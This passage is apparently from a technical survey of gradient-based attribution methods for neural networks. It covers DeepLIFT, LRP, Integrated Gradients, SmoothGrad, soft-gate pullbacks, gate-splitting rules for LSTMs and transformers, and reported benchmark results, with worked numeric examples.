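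| Unit | Pre-activation, reference → actual | Output, reference → actual | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | ½ |
| 3 | 1 → −1 | 1 → 0 | ½ |

The multiplier from x₁ to the output is 1 − 1 − ½ = −½. Since x₁ changed by 2, its score is −1, while x₂ did not change and scores 0. The scores sum to −1, which equals the change in the output from 2 to 1. The score for x₁ also matches occlusion, unlike the score from gradient times input. The soft gate accounts for unit 3 closing between the reference and the input.

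Shrikumar and colleagues advise using domain knowledge to choose the reference. For handwritten digits they use a black image, because the background is black. For DNA they use shuffled versions of the sequence as references and average the scores. Where no neutral input exists, the scores from one reference measure contributions only relative to that reference.

The Rescale rule can still give no credit to an input that affects the output. For example, the smaller of two positive numbers can be written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (2, 1) with a zero reference, Rescale gives x₂ all the credit, although the result depends on both numbers. The RevealCancel rule assigns separate multipliers to positive and negative changes. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, it averages the effect of adding the positive part before the negative part and after it. Here,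 the positive change of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 2 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, or 1.5 on average. The negative change lowers the output by 0.5 on average. Each input then scores 0.5.

### Several rules as one modified gradient

The modified gradient of Ancona and colleagues, with a function g in place of the slope of each nonlinearity f, also covers LRP-ε and DeepLIFT. These methods differ from gradient times input only in g and in the final multiplication:

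| Method | g at a nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| LRP-ε, with negligible ε | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

The bar marks values at the reference input. The proof for LRP uses induction, starting at the output and moving backward. At the output, relevance equals f(z), so dividing it by z in the propagation rule produces the factor f(z)/z. The same step applies at each layer below.

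In a ReLU network, f(z)/z is the ordinary gate, and LRP-ε becomes gradient times input. If the network has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same scores. For tanh, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z, which makes it a sensible soft gate. The sigmoid equals ½ at z = 0, so its ratio f(z)/z becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25, and just below zero the ratio is large and negative. Ancona and colleagues found that on sigmoid and softplus networks, LRP-ε concentrated its scores on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful maps.

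DeepLIFT avoids this failure because it divides one difference by another. In most of the tests, it closely approximated Integrated Gradients with a single backward pass. The exception was networks that multiply activations together, where DeepLIFT can lose conservation.

The alpha-beta rule does not fit this scheme, in which g depends only on the pre-activation and its reference value. The z-plus gate, 1 − N_k/P_k, also depends on the positive and negative contributions that make up the pre-activation. A unit with contributions of 3 and −2 has the same pre-activation as a unit with a single contribution of 1, but their gates are 1/3 and 1, respectively.

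### Backward passes as games

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the alpha-beta rule and the gradient in one framework, as a game between two players that starts at the output and moves toward the inputs. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to the layer below. Crossing a negative weight gives the turn to the opponent.

In the Stopping Game, chance selects the next unit with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. The payoffs make continuing worthwhile exactly when the unit's pre-activation is positive, so optimal play reproduces the ReLU gates. Each step is also multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, which cancels the normalization of the probabilities. The gradient at an input is the weighted frequency of paths that arrive there on the first player's turn, minus that of paths that arrive on the opponent's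 turn.

The calculation for x₁ in the three-unit network starts with the output weights 1, −2 and 1, which give a factor of 4 and probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each hidden unit has a factor of 2 and sends half of its paths to each input. A path reaches x₁ through unit 1 with probability 1/8, and multiplying by 4 × 2 gives a contribution of 1. A path reaches x₁ through unit 2 with probability 1/4, which gives 2, but this is subtracted because the path arrives on the opponent's turn. The player stops at unit 3, so that unit contributes nothing. The first entry of the gradient is therefore 1 − 2 = −1.

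In the Routing Game, positive and negative contributions form separate streams, and the players choose where to go within each. They receive a reward for keeping their choice random, and a temperature τ sets the size of that reward. Working with logarithms of the contributions, the best choice is to select unit j with probability proportional to

|z_jk|^(1/τ).

At τ = 1, these probabilities are the alpha-beta shares, and the paper proves that the game recovers the full family of alpha-beta rules. In this game, α and β weight the two streams, and ε becomes an option to leave the game.

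The temperature τ controls how evenly the routing divides the signal. Unit 1 received contributions of 2 and 1, so at τ = 1 the shares are 0.67 and 0.33. They become 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = ½, and 0.59 and 0.41 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the larger contribution's share approaches 1. The implementation changes only the routing and keeps the activations of the original forward pass, because recomputing them at the new temperature would mean explaining a different calculation.

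### Sharper maps on a vision transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* tested the Routing Game on ViT-B/16, an image classifier that divides a picture into patches and relates them through attention. The images came from 50 ImageNet classes and had pixel masks of the objects. A grid search on 50 validation images chose the settings of every method that had any, and each chosen setting then ran once on 565 test images. The table gives results for the settings with the best localisation:

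| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Routing Game, τ = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The localisation score measures how much of the attribution falls on the object. Pixel flipping is a deletion test that tracks the class score as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the attribution map changes when the input changes slightly.

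The tuned game, which used τ = 0.4 and gave less weight to attention to patches with uncertain scores, had a clear and statistically significant lead over every baseline in localisation. However, it did worse than the game at τ = 1 on both pixel flipping and sensitivity. Choosing settings for faithfulness instead improved the flipping score to 6.78, but AttnLRP still did better. Temperature had a large effect on localisation, with the score falling from 0.723 at τ = 0.3 to 0.461 at τ = 1 around the chosen setting.

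The localisation result also held outside the original data. On the Pascal VOC image collection, the game kept its settings while the baselines were retuned, and it scored 0.459 against 0.413 for the best baseline. On two convolutional networks it led by 0.685 to 0.613 and by 0.719 to 0.711, but LRP rules again did better at pixel flipping. A classifier may use the water around a boat, and a sharper map that leaves out the water scores higher on localisation but omits evidence the network relied on. The paper warns that sharper routing can have this effect. Its results therefore support the tuned game more as a way to find objects than as an account of what the classifier used.

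The proofs cover less than the experiments. They are exact for ReLU networks, but in a transformer they hold only if the backward pass treats the attention pattern, the normalisation statistics and the gates of the smooth activation functions as constants. A temperature other than 1 departs from the alpha-beta rule. The paper presents its games as representations of known rules and accepts that other games may fit the same network. At a skip connection, where a layer's input is added to its output, the players take either branch with probability ½. This split is a convention, and a different one would change each branch's relevance in the Routing Game.

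## Softened gates and averaged gradients

DeepLIFT softens a gate by replacing it with the average slope of the nonlinearity between a reference and the actual input. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad soften gates indirectly, by averaging many ordinary gradients computed with hard gates at different inputs. A gate that is open at half of those inputs therefore counts as ½ in the average. Later methods put a soft gate into the backward pass and need only one.

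### Averages along a path

The function f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) equals 1 at x = 2. Its gradient there is 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 2, twice the output. The score is too high because it doesn't account for the interval from 0 to 1, where the ReLU is closed.

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over the straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input:

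scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

With a baseline of 0, the gate in the example is closed for the first half of the line and open for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the output. The scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, because integrating a function's slope along a line gives the change in the function.

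Software replaces the integral with a sum. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the usual loop, which multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next point and adds the products. More steps bring the sum closer to the integral but need more backward passes. In the example, 10 steps give 0.8 and 100 steps give 0.98.

For a single ReLU, the average gate along the line is the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier. The two methods also agree on the three-unit network, which has only one hidden layer, but they can differ when one gate feeds into another. Take f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), where the output is 1, with a baseline of (0, 0). The inner gate is open for the last half of the line and the outer gate for the last third, so x₁ affects the output for a third of the line. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 2/3 and x₂ a score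 of 1/3. DeepLIFT averages each gate separately and gets ½ for both. It multiplies the two averages for x₁, which passes through both gates, and uses only the outer one for x₂, so each input gets a score of ½. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, but only Integrated Gradients accounts for the fact that, along this line, the outer gate never opens without the inner one.

The method depends on a supposedly neutral baseline and on the intermediate inputs between that baseline and the real input. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, objects that these intermediate inputs may be physically meaningless. A mixture of a real atmospheric state and a blank one may correspond to no possible weather, yet the method gives the gates at that point as much weight as those at the real input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*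 averages the scores over several randomly drawn paths, which reduces the noise but still relies on intermediate inputs.

### Averages over noise

SmoothGrad needs no baseline, because it averages gradients only in the neighbourhood of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the partial derivatives at one pixel along a line segment so short that the images at its two ends looked the same to a person. The network classified every image on the segment correctly, but the derivatives for red, green and blue changed considerably. They suggested that much of the noise in gradient maps comes from such small-scale fluctuations. Their method adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to the input, computes the gradient, and repeats this many times to estimate

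E[∇f(x + ε)].

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a more general form in which the neighbouring inputs can come from any distribution.

The effect on one gate has an exact formula. If a unit computes z = w·x + b, the noise shifts z by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The gate is open whenever the shifted value is positive, so its average is

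Φ(z / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This soft gate is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.84 one standard deviation above it and 0.16 one below. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2 with σ = 1, it is 0.84, and multiplying by the input gives 1.68. SmoothGrad therefore doesn't satisfy completeness, even in an example where Integrated Gradients does.

The averaged gradient is also the exact gradient of the function obtained by averaging f itself over the noise. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) builds on this idea of a smoothed surrogate. It measures an explanation's complexity by the fine spatial detail, or high frequencies, in the input gradient. It measures the faithfulness lost through smoothing by the gap in expected frequency between the original network and the surrogate. This gap is an incomplete measure of lost faithfulness because two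 functions can contain the same frequencies and still depend on different pixels.

Sampling also adds error. *Playing the Network Backward* uses 50 samples in its SmoothGrad runs. With that many, the estimate of a gate whose true average is 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.05, and reducing that to 0.005 takes 5,000 samples. The result also depends on σ, and Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptGrad* that people usually set it by hand or by a rule of thumb. They attribute part of the remaining noise to samples outside the valid range of the input, as when noise makes a black pixel darker than black.

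Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) introduce SmoothDiff in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. The method replaces SmoothGrad's sampling with a calculation of expected derivatives at the nonlinearities only, since the linear layers have the same derivative everywhere. They report that SmoothDiff is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad.

### Soft gates in a single pass

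Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, softened the gates to defend explanations against attack. An attacker can alter an image so that its attribution map turns into a chosen target map. How far the map can move depends on how sharply the network's output surface bends, and a ReLU bends abruptly. They therefore compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces each ReLU:

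softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)).

The slope of softplus, and so its gate, is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), an S-shaped curve close to Φ. A smaller β makes the curve gentler and lowers the paper's upper bound on the change in the explanation, which is proportional to β. The paper also links softplus to SmoothGrad by proving that, for a single ReLU unit, the softplus gate is the average of the hard gate under noise from a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but in the paper's tests both softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad were still substantially more robust than the unsmoothed methods.

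The probit gate in *Playing the Network Backward* comes from the Stopping Game, in which a player continues through a unit only if its pre-activation is positive. If the player sees the pre-activation with Gaussian noise added, the chance of continuing is a normal distribution function. The gate is

Φ(μ/σ + λ),

where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation for that unit's pre-activation, computed in one extra pass from an assumed variance of the input. A negative λ makes the player cautious. With λ = −1, a unit with μ = 1 and σ = 1 has a gate of 0.5, while a noisier unit with μ = 1 and σ = 4 has a gate of only 0.23. The extra pass raises the time per image on ViT-B/16 from 0.10 to 0.17 seconds. The settings of the tuned Routing Game do not include this gate, so its lead in localisation is no evidence for it.

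In the three-unit network at x = (2, 1), the softened gates give these values (sums computed before rounding):

| Gate | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Signal at (x₁, x₂) | Times input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 3) | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (−0.78, 2.68) | (−1.56, 2.68) | 1.13 |
| Φ(z) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | (−0.84, 2.84) | (−1.69, 2.84) | 1.15 |

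Unit 3 now contributes although it is inactive, unit 2 contributes less, and the signs stay the same. Conservation fails in both softened rows because the attributions don't sum to the output of 1. In the softplus row, replacing the ReLUs also changes the forward pass, so the network being explained outputs 0.74 at this input.

The last row equals the exact SmoothGrad result for input noise of 1/√2, because all three units have weight vectors of length √2. When the lengths differ, a single scale for all gates no longer matches input noise, and the explanation can depend on the arbitrary scaling of a unit's weights. For example, multiplying unit 3's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the pre-activation becomes −10, the gate Φ(z) falls to nearly 0, and the signal changes from (−0.84, 2.84) to (−0.68, 2.68). This rescaling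 doesn't affect SmoothGrad or the probit gate, because both divide z by a noise scale that grows with the weights.

### Pullbacks and gradients

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, Satkiewicz (2025) introduced excitation pullbacks, which use soft gates only in the backward pass. In the current version, Satkiewicz and colleagues call them Semantic Pullbacks and extend them beyond ReLU networks.

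A pullback treats the network as a matrix product whose gates happen to have certain values at this input, and returns the row of coefficients in front of x. It detaches the gates, whereas a gradient also includes how the gates change with the input. At a ReLU the two agree, because a hard gate is constant on either side of the threshold. They differ for SiLU, a smooth activation function that multiplies z by the soft gate s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The pullback passes the signal through s(z), while the gradient passes it through

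s(z) + z · s(z) · (1 − s(z)).

| z | SiLU output | Pullback gate | Pullback gate × z | Gradient | Gradient × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.18 |

The pullback gate is f(z)/z, the ratio that LRP-ε uses, so multiplying it by z always gives the output. It suits dividing up the output, while the gradient is correct for predicting the effect of a small change. The same detaching also applies to normalisation statistics and attention weights.

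Semantic Pullbacks then soften the gates. At a ReLU, the backward gate is Φ(z/τ), where the temperature τ sets the width of the transition. At a max-pooling layer, each position i in the window receives a share of the signal equal to

exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

If a max-pooling window holds two values, 1.0 and 0.9, the usual backward rule sends all the attribution to the first, and a slight change in the image can send it all to the second. A softmax with temperature τ = 0.3 instead gives them shares of 0.58 and 0.42. Unlike softplus smoothing, this method leaves the forward pass unchanged.

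The effect of softening is visible near a point where a gate flips. In the three-unit network with x₂ = 1, lowering x₁ from 1.05 to 0.95 closes unit 2 and opens unit 3, and the gradient jumps from (−1, 3) to (0, 2). With the gates Φ(z), the signal moves only from (−0.54, 2.50) to (−0.51, 2.45). The outputs, 1.95 and 2, are also close together. However, the slope of the output with respect to x₁ does change from −1 to 0, and the first component of the soft signal matches neither value.

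### Results on three image classifiers

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared pullbacks with gradients on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using three pretrained classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet50 and VGG11, and the vision transformer PVT. They set τ to 0.6 for ReLUs and 0.3 for max-pooling. In each comparison, they replaced the gradient with a pullback and changed nothing else. They tested the plain map, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which also adds noise to the network's weights), and an ascent method that changes the image in five steps to raise the class score and uses the total change as the map.

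Five metrics, four procedures and three networks give 60 comparisons. The pullback was better in 46 and worse in 7, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, and the other 7 were inconclusive. The intervals were not adjusted for the number of comparisons. The pullback was better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the two convolutional networks and in 13 of the 20 on PVT. For the rest of the PVT comparisons, the table of intervals shows 4 worse and 3 inconclusive, but the text reports 5 worse and 2 inconclusive.

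The plain maps had these average scores, with the gradient first and the soft pullback second:

| Metric | ResNet50 | VGG11 | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 → 6.0 | 100.1 → 16.3 | 8.9 → 6.3 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.634 → 0.746 | 0.544 → 0.614 | 0.557 → 0.617 |
| Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | 0.241 → 0.389 | 0.457 → 0.606 | 0.105 → 0.119 |
| Monotonicity Correlation (higher is better) | 0.275 → 0.420 | 0.316 → 0.375 | 0.185 → 0.164 |
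| Max Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.952 → 0.119 | 0.898 → 0.212 | 1.034 → 1.066 |

Focus measures how much of the attribution falls on the target class in a mosaic of several images. Faithfulness Correlation compares the scores of groups of patches with the drop in the class score when grey replaces them. Monotonicity Correlation compares scores with how much the prediction varies when random values replace the pixels. Infidelity and Focus improved in all 12 of their comparisons and Max Sensitivity in 11, but the two correlations improved in 11 of 24. The pullback did worse in 7 cases, 5 of them on Monotonicity Correlation.

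The largest gains are in Infidelity, which depends on scale. It changes the image by an amount I and computes the average of

(map · I − drop in the class score)².

Doubling every score in a map changes this metric without changing the relative importance of the pixels. Soft gates alter the size of the signal, so without a correction, the fall from 83.3 to 6.0 could have been partly due to rescaling. According to their appendix, Satkiewicz and colleagues multiplied each map by the best constant before computing the metric, so overall size does not explain the gain.

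With a scaling constant of 0, the rescaled Infidelity equals the mean squared drop in the class score, so no optimally scaled map can do worse than that. The mean squared drop on ResNet50 must therefore be at least about 83, and the soft pullback leaves at most 7% of it unexplained. But the soft pullback's Faithfulness Correlation on the same network is only 0.39. One likely reason is that predicting the average drop improves a map's Infidelity even if the map doesn't identify which patches cause larger drops, while the correlation depends only on differences between drops. The two numbers are also not directly comparable, because the tests use different replacement values and the correlation ignores the signs of the scores.

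On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients had an Infidelity of 66.8 and DeepLIFT had 73.2. These maps normally already include a factor of the input, and the metric then multiplies them by a pixel difference, which may put them at a disadvantage. The comparison left out LRP, guided backpropagation and softplus smoothing, the closest alternatives among methods that change the backward gate. It does not establish that Φ(z/τ) is better than other soft gates, and a logistic gate gave similar results in exploratory tests.

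The ascent version had the lowest Infidelity on every network (5.4 on ResNet50, 5.6 on VGG11 and 1.6 on PVT) and beat gradient ascent in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its pictures show recognisable features of the target class where gradient ascent usually produces noise, but its maps for two different classes were also more alike. These pictures show how the image could change toward a class, which may not be what supported the original prediction.

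Tests at different temperatures suggest that the ReLU gates produce most of the gain. On ResNet50, Infidelity was 25.5 at τ = 0.3, 7.8 at 0.4, 6.0 at 0.6 and 6.6 at 1. With the pooling made almost hard again (τ = 0.01), it was 5.8. On VGG11, the same change improved Infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1 but made the attributions less stable, raising Max Sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.56. A batch of ten images on ResNet50 took 0.097 seconds with the soft pullback, 0.064 with the gradient and 2.6 with SmoothGrad.

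### The claim of an implicit linear model

The 2025 version made the stronger claim that soft gates reveal a simpler model on which the network's decision mainly depends. The argument starts from the paths between the inputs and the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights and gates along it, so the inputs affect which paths count only by changing the gates.

Satkiewicz proposed the "path stability hypothesis" that the on-off patterns largely settle during training and the size of the final pre-activations reflects the settled pattern. If so, the network would behave approximately like a kernel machine, a model that is linear in a fixed set of features. A pullback that favours strongly active units would point in roughly the same direction as the kernel machine's gradient, and the hard gates of weakly active units would only add noise. Satkiewicz expected the hypothesis to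 hold only partially and described the formal work as partly speculative.

The main evidence was that the pullbacks look like recognisable objects. Guided backpropagation shows that a recognisable picture need not reflect the decision. The proof that it recovers the image does not apply here, because soft gates keep negative signals, but the absence of that flaw is not evidence for a stable set of paths. A direct test would record the gates throughout training and check whether they settle. Another would compare the output of the soft-gated model with that of the real network. In the three-unit network, the soft-gated output is

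1.00 × 3 − 2 × 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × (−1) ≈ 1.15,

which is also the sum of the pullback's scores. The scores divide up this number exactly, while the real output is 1. The current version's results don't include such a comparison for the three classifiers. It now motivates the soft gate as an average over small local changes and leaves the study of stable paths to future work.

### Gates that do not vary independently

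The new justification assumes that pre-activations vary independently, but Satkiewicz and colleagues do not test this assumption. It is unnecessary with one hidden layer, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With two or more hidden layers, each path contains a product of gates, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the gates are uncorrelated.

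Multiplying soft gates can underestimate or overestimate the size of the averaged gradient. ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), and under input noise with standard deviation 1 its two gates always open together, so the averaged gradient at x = 1 is Φ(1) = 0.84. Soft gates with τ = 1 multiply to 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71, and ten ReLUs in a row would give 0.18. The function ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is 0 for every x, so its averaged gradient is also 0, but its soft gates at x = 1 are 0.84 and 0.16, which multiply with the minus sign to give −0.13.

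A soft pullback is an exact average only under a different kind of noise, in which each gate is disturbed independently while the forward activations stay fixed. That average includes combinations of open and closed gates that no input can produce. In real networks, units in one layer receive overlapping inputs and feed the same units above, so there is little reason to expect independence.

The benchmark results also suggest that soft pullbacks are more than a fast version of SmoothGrad. On ResNet50, SmoothGrad scored 66.9 on Infidelity and 0.64 on Max Sensitivity, while the soft pullback scored 6.0 and 0.12. Too few samples or a different noise level could explain part of this gap, and matching the two noise scales unit by unit would show how much remains. Until someone does this, the soft pullback's better scores can't be attributed to a more accurate average over neighbouring images.

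## Signals passing through gated layers and attention

A ReLU's gate depends on the same number that it lets through. Many networks, including most current language models, also multiply two separately computed values. One, the content, carries information, and the other, a forward gate, sets how much of the content passes through. Softening a backward gate doesn't change the prediction, but a forward gate helps compute the prediction and depends on the input, as the content does. The backward pass therefore has to divide the credit for their product between the content and the forward gate.

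### One output and two factors

When a forward gate a = 0.5 multiplies content b = 4, the output y = a × b is 2. The derivative of y is 4 with respect to a and 0.5 with respect to b, so gradient times input assigns 2 to the gate and 2 to the content, for a total of 4, twice the output. Each derivative holds the other factor fixed, so each factor gets credit for the whole product. Conservation holds in ReLU networks without biases because multiplying the input by a positive k multiplies the output by k. That argument fails here because multiplying both factors by k multiplies the output by k².

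The same doubling occurs when both factors of a product depend on one input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two weights turn an input of 3 into 12 and 15, which are multiplied to give 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

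Three rules restore the total:

| Rule | Score of the gate (0.5) | Score of the content (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Half rule | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Content-only rule | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional rule | 0.22 | 1.78 | 2 |

The half rule splits the relevance equally, which agrees with the Shapley value. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders of introducing the factors. Starting from zero, the first factor introduced adds nothing and the second adds 2, so each gets 1 on average. The content-only rule treats the gate as a fixed weight, so the signal that reaches the content is the incoming signal times the gate's value, 0.5. The forward gate therefore also acts as a soft gate in the backward pass.

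The half rule gives the gate half of the credit regardless of its effect. Even a gate of 1, which leaves the content unchanged, receives half. The shares also depend on how the software groups a product of three factors. The rule gives a, b and c shares of ¼, ¼ and ½ for (a × b) × c, and ½, ¼ and ¼ for a × (b × c), although the two expressions compute the same function.

When one word supplies the content and another opens the gate, the content-only rule gives the second word no credit through this product, even though the output would vanish without it. Neither rule matches occlusion, because setting either factor to zero removes the full output of 2.

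The proportional rule, which *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) lists alongside the other two, gives a gate a with content value b a share of a/(a + b). The sum a + b has no meaning in the network and can come close to zero. For a = 0.5 and b = −0.49, the output is −0.245, but the gate receives a score of −12.25 and the content value a score of about 12.

### Memory gates in LSTMs

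These rules first came into use for the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory c. At step t it computes

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t and h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t).

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i_t sets how much of the new candidate g_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory the network passes on as h_t. All three are sigmoid outputs, so their values lie between 0 and 1.

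*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) mentions earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when the gates take part in the backward pass, so it treats the gates as weights specific to one time step. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) treats the output gate as a fixed operation on the memory. Both treatments are forms of the content-only rule.

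Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared the rules in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) and found that the content-only rule gave the most pertinent results on standard LSTMs. They connect this rule to deep Taylor decomposition, where it corresponds to the nearest reference point at which the gated product is zero. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so only the content can make the product zero.

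Repeated halving may also explain the result. Suppose a forget gate of 1 keeps a value in memory for ten steps while nothing new enters. The half rule assigns half of the relevance to the forget gate at each step, so only (½)¹⁰, about 0.1%, reaches the value's source through the memory, compared with all of it under the content-only rule.

Another experiment by Arras and colleagues supports giving the gates a share of the relevance. In its reward task, coins count only if the agent has a moneybag. The half and proportional rules detected the moneybag event because they let relevance flow through the gate. The moneybag affects the reward only by making the coins count, and a content-only rule leaves out this kind of influence. Arras and colleagues also adapted the LSTM to make the relevance flow more stable, and in the adapted network, giving the gates a share led to earlier detection of relevant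 events.

### Feed-forward gates and state-space models

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream.

In many recent language models, the feed-forward layer is a SwiGLU block. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums, s and v, and outputs SiLU(s) × v, where SiLU(s) is s times a sigmoid of s. With s = 2 and v = 3, the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Gradient times input assigns a score of 6.54 to s and 5.28 to v, a total of 11.83. The score for s exceeds the output because the slope of SiLU at 2 is larger than the ratio SiLU(2)/2.

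Two rules together correct both errors. The half rule splits 5.28 equally, giving 2.64 each to SiLU(s) and v. The identity rule then passes the relevance of SiLU(s) to s unchanged, which means multiplying the signal by SiLU(s)/s, the same factor a pullback uses. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the activation functions of the feed-forward layers.

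State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a recurrent memory. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes Mamba-2 as multiplying its previous state by a decay between 0 and 1, adding a term from the current token, and later multiplying the value read from the state by another factor. The decay and that factor both depend on the input, so an attribution method must again choose whether to treat each one as a gate or as content.

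*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to these models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) credits it with the identity rule for activation functions, and credits both it and the LSTM study with the half rule for multiplicative gates. Applying the half rule to the decay would halve the relevance on the memory path at every step, as it does in an LSTM. Detaching the decay, which treats it as a constant in the backward pass, avoids this. If ten decays of 0.9 shrink a token's contribution to 0.35 of its original size, the token's relevance shrinks by the same factor, but the tokens that set the decays receive no relevance for doing so.

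### Attention weights

An attention head scores a query vector from one token against a key vector from each token that the head can attend to. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The weights act as forward gates on the value vectors, which carry the content.

In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues analysed conservation in transformers module by module and found that existing methods could violate it badly. To remedy this, they detach parts of the forward computation before the backward pass. For attention, this gives the content-only rule, which detaches the attention weights so that the head becomes linear in its values and all relevance follows the value path.

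AttnLRP, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), also sends relevance through the weights. It applies the half rule to the product of weights and values and again to the product of queries and keys. Between these two products, it uses a Taylor expansion of the softmax. If sⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the effect of that weight on the output, then the signal at the token's score is

sⱼ · (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ).

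A score therefore gets a positive signal only if its token contributes more than the weighted average.

Detaching the attention weights and applying the AttnLRP rules give different attributions in a head with two tokens. Suppose the scores are 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are 4 and 0. The output is 3. Detaching the weights attributes all 3 to the first token's value. The AttnLRP rules attribute 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to the weights. The signal at the first score is then half of 0.75 × (4 − 3), or 0.375, and multiplying it by the score gives 0.41. The second score is 0, so it receives nothing. The value and the scores together receive 1.91, which leaves 1.09 of the output unattributed.

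The loss occurs because a softmax does not output zero when its inputs are zero. With both scores at 0, the weights would be 0.5 each and the head would output 2. The Taylor expansion assigns this part to a constant that is not attributed to any token. The identity rule would instead require dividing each weight by its score, and this ratio becomes unstable when the score is near zero, as it does for the sigmoid under LRP-ε.

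*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on image transformers. Detaching the attention weights retained 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's route through the softmax retained 0.29. On the image classifier ViT-B, AttnLRP's route located the object better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. Nishankar and colleagues chose detached weights because they wanted relevance scores that add up to the class score. That choice does not show which map is more faithful, because a rule can account for the whole output and still leave out the tokens that directed the attention.

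AttnLRP scores can also steer a model. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, adjust a model's keys and values at every generated token so that more relevance falls on the image or audio and less on the text. A penalty keeps the predictions close to the original ones. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The scores were useful as a training signal, but the gain doesn't prove that they divided the credit correctly in the unmodified model.

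### Normalisation layers

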